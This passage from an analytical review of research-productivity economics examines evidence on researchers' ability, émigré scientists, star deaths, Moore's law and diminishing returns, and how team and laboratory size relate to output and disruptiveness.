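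These results weaken the claim that luck in early funding creates most of the inequality in output. They do not rule out cumulative advantage in general, since one grant is a small part of a career and applicants near a cut-off are all fairly strong. There is also evidence of compounding among the Brazilian fellowship holders in the previous section. Frota and colleagues compared researchers at similar stages of their careers and found that inequality in publications was greater in groups with longer careers. Fixed differences in ability would not produce this by themselves, because someone who always writes four papers a year will have twice as many as someone who always writes two, whether they have both worked for five years or thirty.

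The advantage therefore seems to grow over time, possibly because of reputation or resources, or because some people learn faster. The growth was clearest in the physical sciences, engineering and biology, where professors usually run research groups. In several other areas, the advantage grew less or shrank.

### Employers and junior staff

A scientist's employer may be a larger and longer-lasting advantage than a grant. Professors at prestigious universities publish more, but prestigious universities also try to hire the most productive people. Samuel Way and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *Productivity, Prominence, and the Effects of Academic Environment*, published in 2019. They studied 2,453 early-career computer scientists at all 205 PhD-granting computer science departments in the United States and Canada.

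Way and colleagues matched researchers with similar backgrounds who worked in departments of different prestige, and researchers in similar departments who had trained at different places. Those in more prestigious departments went on to publish more. The prestige of where they had trained made little difference to how much they published, although it did affect how often others cited them. If prestigious departments published more only because they attracted abler people, the matched researchers should have had similar output wherever they worked. But the matching could only use recorded information, and a hiring committee may notice promise in an interview that doesn't show in a publication list.

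In *Labor Advantages Drive the Greater Productivity of Faculty at Elite Universities* (2022), Sam Zhang and colleagues studied 78,802 professors at 262 American universities to find out why those at elite universities publish more. Prestigious universities have more funded graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, so their professors can run larger groups. In fields where group leaders usually share authorship with members, these larger groups led to more papers for the professors. The number of papers that professors wrote without group members rose little with prestige, and group members were not much more productive at elite universities. Zhang and colleagues conclude that differences in labour explain the greater output of elite researchers more than differences in talent do.

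This explains a lot about why one university's professors publish more than another's, but less about why professors in the same department differ. Much of the inequality described in the previous section remains between people with similar jobs. Ability may also help a professor win grants and attract students. If so, a large group is partly a result of ability, and a comparison that holds group size constant leaves out one of the ways ability raises output.

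### Errors in both directions

The Olympiad figures give a rough estimate of how much of the inequality test scores explain. If the scores were normally distributed, a participant at the 90th percentile of scores would later have about twice as many publications as one at the 10th, and more than three times as many citations. Among American professors, the 90th percentile of productivity was 29 times the 10th. If output varied as widely among Olympiad participants as productivity does among those professors, scores would explain about 5 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of publications and 13 per cent for citations.

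These shares understate the role of ability in general, because everyone in the sample was already exceptional. Suppose the correlation between ability and the logarithm of output in a whole population is 0.5, so that ability accounts for a quarter of the variance. Among the top 1 per cent by ability, the standard deviation of ability is only about a third as large, so the correlation falls to about 0.18 and ability accounts for just 3 per cent of the variance, even though a given increase in ability still raises output by as much as it does in the whole population.

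Errors in the test, by contrast, make each step look less valuable than it is. A contestant may have a bad day or have seen a similar problem before. If such luck accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in Olympiad scores, the true slope would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times the measured one. The exam also leaves out some of what a researcher needs. Agarwal and Gaule point out that contestants know every problem has a solution and must find it quickly and alone, while research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses.

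High scores can also bring opportunities, which would make ability look more valuable than it is. A child who does well on the SAT at 13 may get into advanced courses, and an Olympiad medal may help with admission to a leading university. If the courses and the university then raise the person's output, the measured link between scores and output will include their effect. Good scores partly reflect earlier teaching and family support, which may continue to help after the test. Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much of a contestant's talent is innate and how much comes from practice.

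No study here directly measures how much of the inequality is due to ability. Bertolotti and colleagues' estimates of scientists' productivity account for about half of the variance in output, but those estimates reflect more than ability. Ability's share of the inequality between established scientists could therefore be larger than the Olympiad scores suggest and still be well under half.

### The exponent for one researcher

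The Olympiad study is the most useful of these for estimating the individual counterpart of κ, because it counts papers and citations, not just whether someone ever published or patented. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.33 times as many publications and 1.6 times as many citations. If half of this effect came from the opportunities that high scores bring, the true multiple could be as low as 1.15. If those opportunities had no effect and 40 per cent of the variance in scores was luck, it could be as high as 2.2.

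Ability has no natural unit, so converting these multiples into an exponent requires an assumption about how large an increase in ability one standard deviation represents. The next table shows the exponents under three possible assumptions, before any correction for luck or opportunity.

| Assumed increase in ability per standard deviation | Exponent for publications | Exponent for citations |
|---|---|---|
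| 10% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

With the corrections, the exponent ranges from about 0.2 to 8. The choice of unit alone changes it sevenfold, more than the corrections for luck and opportunity combined. Proportional scaling, with an exponent of one, lies inside the range, so these studies neither support it nor rule it out. The other studies cannot narrow the range because they mostly measure whether a person reached some level of achievement.

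Even if we knew the exact exponent for one researcher, we would not know κ, because part of what a researcher gains from ability is lost by others, as in Ann and Ben's race. Suppose two equally able professors, Carla and David, supervise five graduate students each, and each student produces one paper a year with a supervisor. If Carla becomes abler and attracts eight of the ten students, her output rises by 60 per cent and David's falls by the same amount. The field still produces ten papers a year, so the field-wide return to ability is zero even though Carla's individual return is large. If David then becomes just as able, the students divide equally again, and neither professor has gained anything.

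Jobs, grants and places in graduate school can work in the same way. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that Olympiad participants would together produce 10 per cent more publications if those from poorer countries were as productive as those from rich ones. They add that mathematics as a whole would gain less if places are limited, because the participants from poorer countries might displace other mathematicians.

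An individual's record can also understate how much their ability contributes to their field. If Carla invents a method that a hundred other researchers use, their papers do not count towards her output, although she may gain citations. Her ability could then raise the field's output by more than it raises her own. Studies of test scores cannot show which effect is stronger, because they compare people working in the same field at the same time. Deaths, expulsions and migrations of scientists provide a closer test, because they change who is working in a field.

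## Does a field advance faster when it gains more or better researchers?

A field that suddenly gains able researchers does not always produce more. When Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States in the 1990s, the total number of papers barely changed. But American patenting rose in the fields of chemists who had fled Nazi Germany. Over longer periods, some technologies have needed far more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

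### Arrivals

Soviet mathematicians spent decades largely cut off from the West. The authorities opened letters from abroad, and nobody could publish outside the country without special permission. Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different areas. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States.

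In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran used this difference in specialisms to measure the émigrés' effect. They compared Americans who had worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with Americans who had not, before and after 1992. The émigrés gave the country better researchers as well as more of them. They added only about 1 per cent to the number of American mathematicians, but from 1992 to 2008 they published 27 papers each on average, while the average American published 7.

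The Americans whose work most resembled the Soviets' published less. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American with exactly the Soviet mix of subjects lost 0.13 papers a year compared with one who worked on unrelated subjects. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of what the average American published. Americans in the Soviet specialisms were also more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper.

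To find the effect on the total, Borjas and Doran used each American's record up to 1991 to project how much that person would have published afterwards.

| Papers a year, 1992 to 1999 | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most Soviet-like work (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least Soviet-like work (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
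| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The émigrés' papers made up for part of the shortfall among Americans, and the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance. In a second projection, which covers 1992 to 2008, total output is 284 papers a year higher than it would have been without the émigrés, but chance could explain that difference too.

Borjas and Doran conclude that the Soviet émigrés did not greatly enlarge American mathematics. The longer projection is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the data are compatible with the émigrés adding all of their papers to the total or none. They wrote about 430 papers a year in that period, and the margin of error on the total is about 330 papers in either direction.

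Counting papers is also a poor way to measure progress when the number of jobs and journal pages hardly changes. Between 1990 and 1995, full-time posts in PhD-granting departments for mathematicians with doctorates rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and in the leading departments they fell. If journals print the same number of papers but choose better ones, mathematics advances faster without the count rising. Citations were about 4 per cent higher than projected, which hints at this, but that increase was also within the margin of error.

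An earlier group of refugees seems to have had a larger effect. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and after 1938 from Austrian ones too. Of 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, 93 lost their posts and 26 later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compared 60 classes of technology in which these émigrés held American patents with 106 classes in which only other German chemists did. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

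The estimate of 31 per cent would be too high if the émigrés ended up in fields that were about to grow anyway, or too low if anti-Semitic employers kept them out of the most promising ones. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, wherever those chemists later went. Conditions in America after 1933 could not have influenced which fields these were. The second estimate was an increase of 71 per cent. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the effect shrank when Moser and colleagues allowed for trends that had begun before the émigrés arrived.

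The increase came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields. About three quarters of the extra entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes, which Moser and colleagues take as a sign that invention grew overall instead of moving from one field to another. Inventors who had worked in those fields before 1933 became, if anything, slightly less likely to patent.

American chemistry as a whole may have gained less than 31 per cent. In the same study, the number of first-time inventors entering each class rose from 92 to 112 a year in the émigrés' fields but fell from 144 to 109 in the other fields. Some young chemists may have chosen an émigré's field over another one where they would also have invented something.

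Twenty-six professors added very little to the number of American inventors, although junior German chemists also arrived in the same fields. Most of the professors' influence must have come from what they knew and whom they taught. Their 47 co-inventors had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, mostly in the émigrés' fields. Many of these co-inventors were probably early in their careers, so they would have patented more over time anyway.

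### Departures and deaths

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how universities were affected by dismissing these scientists and by wartime bombing, which destroyed buildings and equipment. A 10 per cent loss of human capital, meaning the scientists and their skills, reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10 per cent loss of physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Research now often depends on much more expensive equipment, so losing a laboratory might do more harm today.

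Moser and colleagues summarise related work by Waldinger, which found that scientists who kept their posts did not become less productive when eminent colleagues left, though doctoral students suffered from losing their supervisors. The departments declined because they hired weaker people afterwards. These findings don't show how much the dismissals slowed chemistry or physics as a whole, because many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad.

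In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the small subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. They identified these subfields with software that compares the wording and keywords of papers, then compared them with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

After a star's death, former collaborators published 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the star published 9 per cent more. The total rose by about 5 per cent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

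The outsiders' additional papers were unusually influential. Outsiders published 38 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent of biomedical papers by citations, but no more that ranked in the bottom quarter. They worked on the subfield's central topics, but their additional papers mostly drew on other literature and did not build on the star's work.

Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that living stars used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders also entered a field less after a star's death when the star's close collaborators held influential positions.

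A star scientist's death removes their reputation and alliances along with their ability, so its effect on their field doesn't show that the ability was worthless. Losing the ability may have slowed the subfield while losing the dominant personality opened it up, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. The outsiders also came from other fields, which may have lost the work they would otherwise have done there.

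### Why the results differ

Chemistry had more room for newcomers than mathematics. There is no limit on the number of patents a patent office can grant, and companies can hire more chemists when the research is profitable. A mathematics department with a fixed number of posts can hire a Soviet professor only in place of someone else. In 1991, an unprecedented 12 per cent of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed.

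Differences between countries support this explanation. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis for the ten countries with the most mathematicians. Mathematicians with Soviet-like specialisms lost more output in countries that received more émigrés, with each émigré weighted by how often others had cited their work. They also lost more in countries whose mathematicians competed more for space in international journals. These two factors accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation between the ten countries, but the sample is tiny, and across 26 countries the share was between 17 and 37 per cent.

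New knowledge did reach American mathematicians. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the country who might help. He then asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, about it and found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990.

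But the Americans who were best placed to use Soviet ideas were also the ones competing with Soviet mathematicians for jobs. Americans in distant fields faced little competition from the Soviets and had little to learn from them. In the ten fields that Americans dominated most, only 5 per cent of references were to papers in fields that the Soviets dominated.

Students with a Soviet supervisor went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but students of Americans with Soviet-like specialisms published less than they would have before 1992. Only about 3 per cent of students had a Soviet supervisor, so Borjas and Doran estimate that the average student was slightly worse off.

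The German chemists also had expertise that Americans lacked, because Germany had led the world in chemistry early in the century. Their arrival mainly benefited people who had not yet chosen a speciality. Mathematics had too few new posts for such people. Established specialists gained little in either field, and after a star researcher died, growth again came from outsiders. Able newcomers seem to help a field most when they bring unfamiliar knowledge and there are jobs for the people they attract.

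These events are imperfect evidence about κ, the field-wide return to ability, because each involved a small group of researchers, while κ describes what would happen if everyone in the field became more able. But they do show that individual and field-wide returns can differ greatly. The average émigré mathematician published four times as many papers as the average American, yet the total number of papers may not have risen.

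### Eighteen times as many researchers

Some fields have gained far more researchers than any group of refugees could have added. The best-known example is the computer chip. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. In the 2020 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues calculate that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, has halved every ten years over about four decades.

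Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort across the American economy has grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, even more than for chips. Nintil points to a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and found a similar decline.

The decline depends on treating steady percentage growth as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, calls this an odd baseline. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which would make chips over 30 million times as dense. The next doubling will add over 30 million times as much density as the first did. With 18 times as many researchers, each will add almost 2 million times as much as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

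Both descriptions are correct, and they correspond to a φ between zero and one. A forecast of how soon the next doubling will come depends on the percentage improvement.

### Harder problems or duplicated work

Research productivity can fall because the remaining problems are harder or because a larger number of researchers duplicate more of each other's work. The equation from the first section has a separate exponent for each, φ for harder problems and λ for duplicated work. Dividing both sides by A turns it into an equation for percentage growth:

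growth rate of A = A^(φ−1) · N^λ · q^κ

Duplication alone cannot explain the record for chips. If φ were exactly one, the first term would drop out, and growth could stay constant while N rose 18-fold only if λ were zero, meaning the additional researchers achieved nothing. Harder problems alone could explain the record, as could many combinations of harder problems and duplication.

Density doubled 25 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is about 4.2 doublings. If researchers' ability did not change, growth stays constant when the loss from harder problems, 25 × (1 − φ), equals the gain from more researchers, 4.2 × λ. The table gives three combinations of φ and λ that meet this condition and what each implies.

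| λ | φ | Speed-up if the number of researchers suddenly doubles | Doublings in density before growth halves, if the number of researchers stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 2 times | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.41 times | 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 1.19 times | 24 |

All three rows fit the history of chips equally well, but they lead to very different predictions. In the first row, new researchers have a large immediate effect, but hard problems soon slow progress again. In the last row, new researchers make little immediate difference, but progress continues for much longer without further hiring.

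We can infer only the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from the historical record, and it is about 6 in every row. This ratio is the return to R&D, r, which is the number of times density doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Models of AI progress also use r for software.

The history of a single technology cannot separate λ from φ because density and the number of researchers both rose steadily. A sudden change in the number of researchers would help, because the effect of λ appears at once while the effect of φ builds up as the technology improves. If the workforce doubled in one year and growth immediately rose by 41 per cent, λ would be about 0.5. But new recruits might need several years of training, and φ would already be affecting growth during that time. Comparing two technologies helps only if they have the same exponents, and there is little reason to expect that.

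### Estimates of λ

Most figures for λ are assumptions. Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity by dividing growth by the number of researchers, which treats λ as one. The first section's model of researchers catching up with the frontier produces a λ of 0.5, but only because of how it describes learning. Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses about AI companies imply a λ of about 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and about 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. If these guesses are right, λ falls as an organisation gets bigger.

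Economists have also estimated the elasticity of patents with respect to research spending, and a 1993 paper by Samuel Kortum gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. That would suggest strongly diminishing returns, but these figures don't estimate λ directly, because a company that spends more may patent a smaller share of its ideas. An estimate for one company also leaves out any effect, good or bad, that its research has on other companies.

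The Soviet mathematicians should provide a better estimate, because their arrival was sudden and unrelated to conditions in American mathematics. Weighted by citations to their earlier work, they increased the supply of mathematicians in the United States by 2.65 per cent. Dividing the change in total papers by that figure gives an elasticity. Allowing for the margin of error, the elasticity is between −2.4 and 0.5 using the projection for the 1990s, and between −0.2 and 3 using the longer projection.

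Those ranges include almost every proposed value, because there were too few arrivals for their effect to stand out from ordinary variation in the number of papers. The arrivals also brought new knowledge and competed for fixed posts, so even a precise estimate would not have isolated the effect of duplication.

The equation itself may be wrong. It assumes that research effort and existing knowledge combine with fixed exponents. Charles Jones, who introduced the equation, wrote of this assumption in 2005 that "we have little reason to believe that it is correct" (quoted in Borjas and Doran). A λ somewhat below one is still the most reasonable assumption, since some duplication is hard to avoid, but the evidence does not justify a more precise value.

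### Average ability in a growing field

A growing field may also have to hire less able people if it already employs the best candidates. As the number of researchers, N, rises, their average ability, q, then falls. In a study that measures only N, the effect of this fall in ability will look like duplicated work.

The size of this effect depends on how unequal researchers are and on how well employers can tell them apart. Suppose a field recruits from a pool of a million people whose research productivity is lognormally distributed, with the 90th percentile 29 times as productive as the 10th, the ratio Bertolotti and colleagues estimated for similar professors. The field grows from 1,000 researchers to 18,000, always hiring those who look most productive. To isolate the effect of hiring, suppose nobody duplicates anyone's work, so the true λ is one.

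| How well employers judge candidates | Average productivity after the expansion, compared with before | Increase in total output | Apparent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 32% | 5.7 times | 0.6 |
| Correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of productivity | 56% | 10 times | 0.8 |
| No better than chance | 100% | 18 times | 1 |

Weaker recruits alone could make λ appear to be 0.6. The better employers are at choosing people, the more exceptional the first 1,000 researchers are, and the more average productivity falls as the field expands. The example probably exaggerates the fall in ability, since the 29-fold ratio is an upper bound and includes advantages that people gain during their careers.

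Bloom and colleagues' measure of effective researchers partly corrects for this by weighting researchers by their pay. But salaries vary far less than estimated productivity, at least among American professors. A recruit who is a third as productive as an established researcher may earn almost as much, in which case the weighting misses most of the difference.

A field can grow without lowering its average ability if the pool of candidates grows too. American mathematics gained 336 unusually productive émigrés from a group that politics had kept away until they could emigrate. Better schooling, or removing barriers that keep talented people out of research, could have the same effect. Average ability can also rise without growth in numbers. Where the émigrés took scarce posts, some less established mathematicians stopped publishing, so the remaining researchers were probably more able on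 average.

Few studies have measured the ability of a whole field's researchers over several decades, so the amount of dilution is unknown. Dilution affects estimates of κ as well as λ. Suppose a study finds that doubling headcount makes progress 1.41 times as fast, an apparent λ of 0.5. If average ability stayed the same, the true λ is also 0.5. If ability fell as fast as it does with perfect hiring in the example, the true λ would be 0.7 with a κ of 0.5, and 0.9 with a κ of 1. With a κ of 2 it would be 1.3, which would mean researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

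## What happens to output when teams and laboratories grow?

Researchers increasingly work in teams. Between 1955 and 2000 the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Expensive equipment can explain part of this, but teams also became more common in fields that need little equipment. Teams wrote 17.5 per cent of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000, and over the same period their share of mathematics papers rose from 19 to 57 per cent.

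Team papers also receive more citations, and their advantage has grown. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Excluding self-citations reduces the advantage by only 5 to 10 per cent. In the 1950s a single author was more likely than a team to write an extremely influential paper, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations.

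These figures are per paper, not per researcher. In the 1990s, papers with two authors received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, or 0.87 times as many per author. If each author worked as hard as a solo author would, the two would have collected more citations by working separately. But a pair may finish a paper in half the time, and citation records don't include how long each author spent on it.

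### The burden of knowledge

Researchers may form teams because none of them knows enough to solve a problem alone. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, Benjamin Jones (2008) starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and learn at a limited rate. As knowledge accumulates, new researchers must either study longer or master a smaller part of their field. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and narrower expertise makes them depend on colleagues. If a problem requires knowing thirty textbooks and nobody can master more than twelve, solving it takes at least three people.

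Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to a history that Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

Jones looked for signs of this burden in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose by 35 per cent, from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which people first patented rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which suggests greater specialisation.

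He then compared technologies, estimating the knowledge behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet people in nearly every field first patented at about age 29. Jones argues that people would avoid a field that required longer study unless it also paid better, so inventors in demanding fields study for about as long as others but learn a narrower subject.

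If Jones is right, a field can need more people per discovery even when nobody duplicates work or wastes time in meetings. In his model, the growing burden slows progress in the same way as the harder problems that φ represents. Greater ability could offset some of this burden, since someone who can master more of a field needs fewer colleagues.

### The cost of coordination

Specialists who share a problem have to keep one another informed. Each of n people can communicate with n − 1 others, and each link joins two people, so there are n(n − 1)/2 possible links. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples that number.

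Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, applied this reasoning to programming in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training, which takes their trainers away from their own work, and everyone has more colleagues to consult.

Five programmers might have four weeks of work left, or 20 person-weeks, when their manager adds five recruits. The recruits need three weeks of training, which takes up 60 per cent of the original programmers' time, so the original five complete only 6 person-weeks of work in that period. All ten then need another 1.4 weeks to finish the remaining 14 person-weeks, and the project takes 4.4 weeks instead of four. If the programmers had twelve weeks of work left, the same recruits would cut the time to 8.4 weeks. Brooks's law is therefore about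 people who join late, and a project that starts with ten programmers may well finish sooner than one that starts with five.

Dividing the work into modules greatly reduces the number of links. The next table assumes that each link takes half an hour of both people's 40-hour week. It compares an undivided group, where everyone coordinates with everyone else, with a group divided into teams of five, where people coordinate within their team and the team leaders also coordinate with each other.

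| People | Links in an undivided group | Weekly hours left for research | Links with teams of five | Weekly hours left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 190 | 10 | 190 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 | 46 | 754 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0 | 390 | 3,610 |

Total research time in the undivided group peaks at 820 hours a week, when the group has about 40 people and they spend half their time coordinating. Beyond that size, each new member takes up more of the group's time than they add. If 100 people are divided into teams of five, they still have 90 per cent of their time for research.

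Dividing work among teams only works if each team can ignore most of what the others are doing. Programmers can agree in advance on what each module must do and then write the modules separately. Researchers often can't plan their work this way, because one team's result may change what the others should try next.

### Laboratory size and output

If larger laboratories were much harder to coordinate, each new member would add less output than the one before. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, looked for this pattern in British biology. They asked 398 group leaders how many people each employed or supervised, and counted the papers each leader had published in five years. The average group had 7.3 people, including the leader, and the average leader had published 22 papers.

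On average, a group twice as large published about 1.5 times as many papers (an elasticity of 0.57). Citations per paper rose much less with group size, with an elasticity of only 0.12. Size explained less than a fifth of the variation in the number of papers.

An elasticity below one suggests that large groups are inefficient, but Cook and colleagues found that a straight line fitted the paper counts well:

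papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (group members other than the leader)

In this equation each member adds 1.9 papers regardless of group size. Papers per person fall as the group grows only because the leader, who accounts for as many papers as five members, makes up a smaller part of it. A leader with four members has 17.7 papers, or 3.5 per person, while a leader with nineteen has 46.2, or 2.3 per person. Output also differed by position, with a postdoctoral researcher adding about 3.5 papers and a PhD student about 1.5.

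Funding is not quite the same as team size, because money buys equipment as well as staff. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the output of 374 Canadian researchers over four years with the size of their grants from the country's main funder of basic science. A 1% larger grant was associated with about 0.4% more papers in animal biology and in ecology and evolution, and 0.84% more in chemistry. For total citations, the increase ranged from 0.73% to 1.14%.

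Fortin and Currie conclude that many small grants achieve more than a few large ones. Their evidence is stronger for papers than for citations, because none of the three elasticities for citations was clearly different from one. They also found that researchers whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more afterwards.

American biomedical laboratories can be much better funded. *Scientific Productivity*, a series of posts by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), part of the US National Institutes of Health, covers 2,938 grant holders. In 2010 NIGMS reported that their median number of papers rose with funding up to about $700,000 a year and then fell. Cook and colleagues point out that NIGMS gave no statistical evidence for the peak. The correlation between funding and papers was only 0.14. In 2015 NIGMS blamed the inefficiency of large laboratories mainly on their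 leaders' limited time. One person can supervise only so many people, and leaders of large laboratories also spend more time on grant applications and administration.

In *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, Wahls (2018) argues for limits on funding per researcher. He reports that an investigator's first standard grant, of about $200,000 a year, leads to about five papers, while a third grant leads to only one more. He also refers to a citation-based NIH analysis in which the return on an extra dollar was highest for laboratories that received about $400,000 a year.

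In *The Rule of 21, Part 2* (Calling Bullshit, 2017), Carl Bergstrom objects that such comparisons are between different people. If review panels can judge ability at all, abler researchers get more money. Giving two more grants to a researcher who has one would then not make her as productive as people who already hold three, because they are abler on average. Taking money from the best-funded researchers could therefore lower total output, even if the curve drawn through everyone's results suggests the opposite. The same problem affects the British figures. If abler leaders run larger groups, their ability could hide a decline in what each new member adds.

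Following the same laboratories over time avoids much of this problem. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022) did so in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, using payroll records from 72 American university campuses. Across different laboratories, publications were strongly related to later funding, which suggests that money goes to laboratories that already publish a lot. Within the same laboratory, an extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more papers over the next few years, while the papers' average citation score hardly changed.

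The people on an average laboratory's payroll wrote 27 papers a year, and $100,000 was 28 per cent of its average direct spending. The elasticity of papers with respect to spending is therefore only about 0.1. This probably understates what research money achieves, because the 27 papers include work that other grants paid for. More than half of the gain also came in the third year after the money arrived, so some of the benefit may have come too late for Sattari and colleagues to count.

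| Study | What increases | What it counts | Elasticity | Output after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook and colleagues | Group size | Papers | 0.57 | 1.5 times |
| Cook and colleagues | Group size | Citations per paper | 0.12 | 1.1 times |
| Fortin and Currie | Grant size | Papers | 0.39 to 0.84 | 1.3 to 1.8 times |
| Fortin and Currie | Grant size | Total citations | 0.73 to 1.14 | 1.7 to 2.2 times |
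| Sattari and colleagues | Funding of the same laboratory | Papers | About 0.1 | 1.1 times |

Other studies disagree about whether large teams are less efficient. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 papers, twelve of which reached a single overall conclusion about research teams. Three of the twelve found diminishing returns to size, three found constant returns and three found increasing returns. Two found that productivity rose and then fell, and one was unclear. According to *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, earlier work suggests that a group needs about five to eight members to be productive, but there is no conclusive evidence that growing beyond that helps.

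λ describes a whole field, so none of these elasticities is an estimate of it. If a field doubled both its leaders and their staff, the average group would stay the same size and the dilution Cook and colleagues describe would not happen. λ could then be close to one even though the elasticity for a single group is 0.57. It could also be lower than 0.57 if the new groups mostly duplicated the work of existing groups.

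### Projects across several universities

Coordination is harder when colleagues work in different places. In *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (2007), Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler studied 491 projects with grants from the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities reported fewer results. Their members also did less to coordinate the work, which accounted for at least part of the difference. The study's survey measure covered more than publications, so the result can't be converted into an elasticity like those in the table.

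Yet papers by authors at several universities can be very successful. *Multi-university research teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) examined 4.2 million papers and found that such collaborations produced the most influential work when they included a leading university. The two results are compatible. The study counted only published papers, so it missed projects that published nothing. Leading universities may also contribute abler researchers or better equipment, which could outweigh the difficulties of working at a distance.

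### Small teams and disruptive work

A team's size may affect the kind of research it does as well as the amount. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They used a measure called the disruption index:

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A paper's D is (i − j)/(i + j + k), where i is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite only its references. The idea is that when a paper sends a field in a new direction, later authors no longer need to cite what came before it. If seven later works cite only the paper, two cite it with its references and one cites only the references, D is (7 − 2)/10, or 0.5. A paper that develops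 existing ideas has a D below zero.

Larger teams produced less disruptive work. As the number of authors rose from one to fifty, papers fell by about 70 percentile points in disruption. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it was not mainly due to who joins large teams. Small teams drew more on older and less popular work, and their papers were recognized later, if at all.

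Findings like these have influenced funding policy. *NIH Seeks Community Input on Proposal to Cap Research Grants* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the NIH asked for comments on limiting the number of grants one investigator can lead. According to R&D World, the proposal cites research suggesting that smaller teams do more transformational work. But some discoveries require a large organisation. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives large telescopes and particle accelerators as examples.

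The disruption index has a serious weakness. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli argue in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2024) that it falls as reference lists get longer, even if research has not changed. The more references a paper has, the more likely it is that later works citing the paper will also cite one of them. Suppose each work that cites the paper has a 3 per cent chance of also citing any given reference, and no later work cites the references without citing the paper. With 20 references, 46 per cent of the works citing the paper will also cite at least one reference, and the index is about 0.09. With 40 references, the share is 70 per cent and the index is about −0.41.

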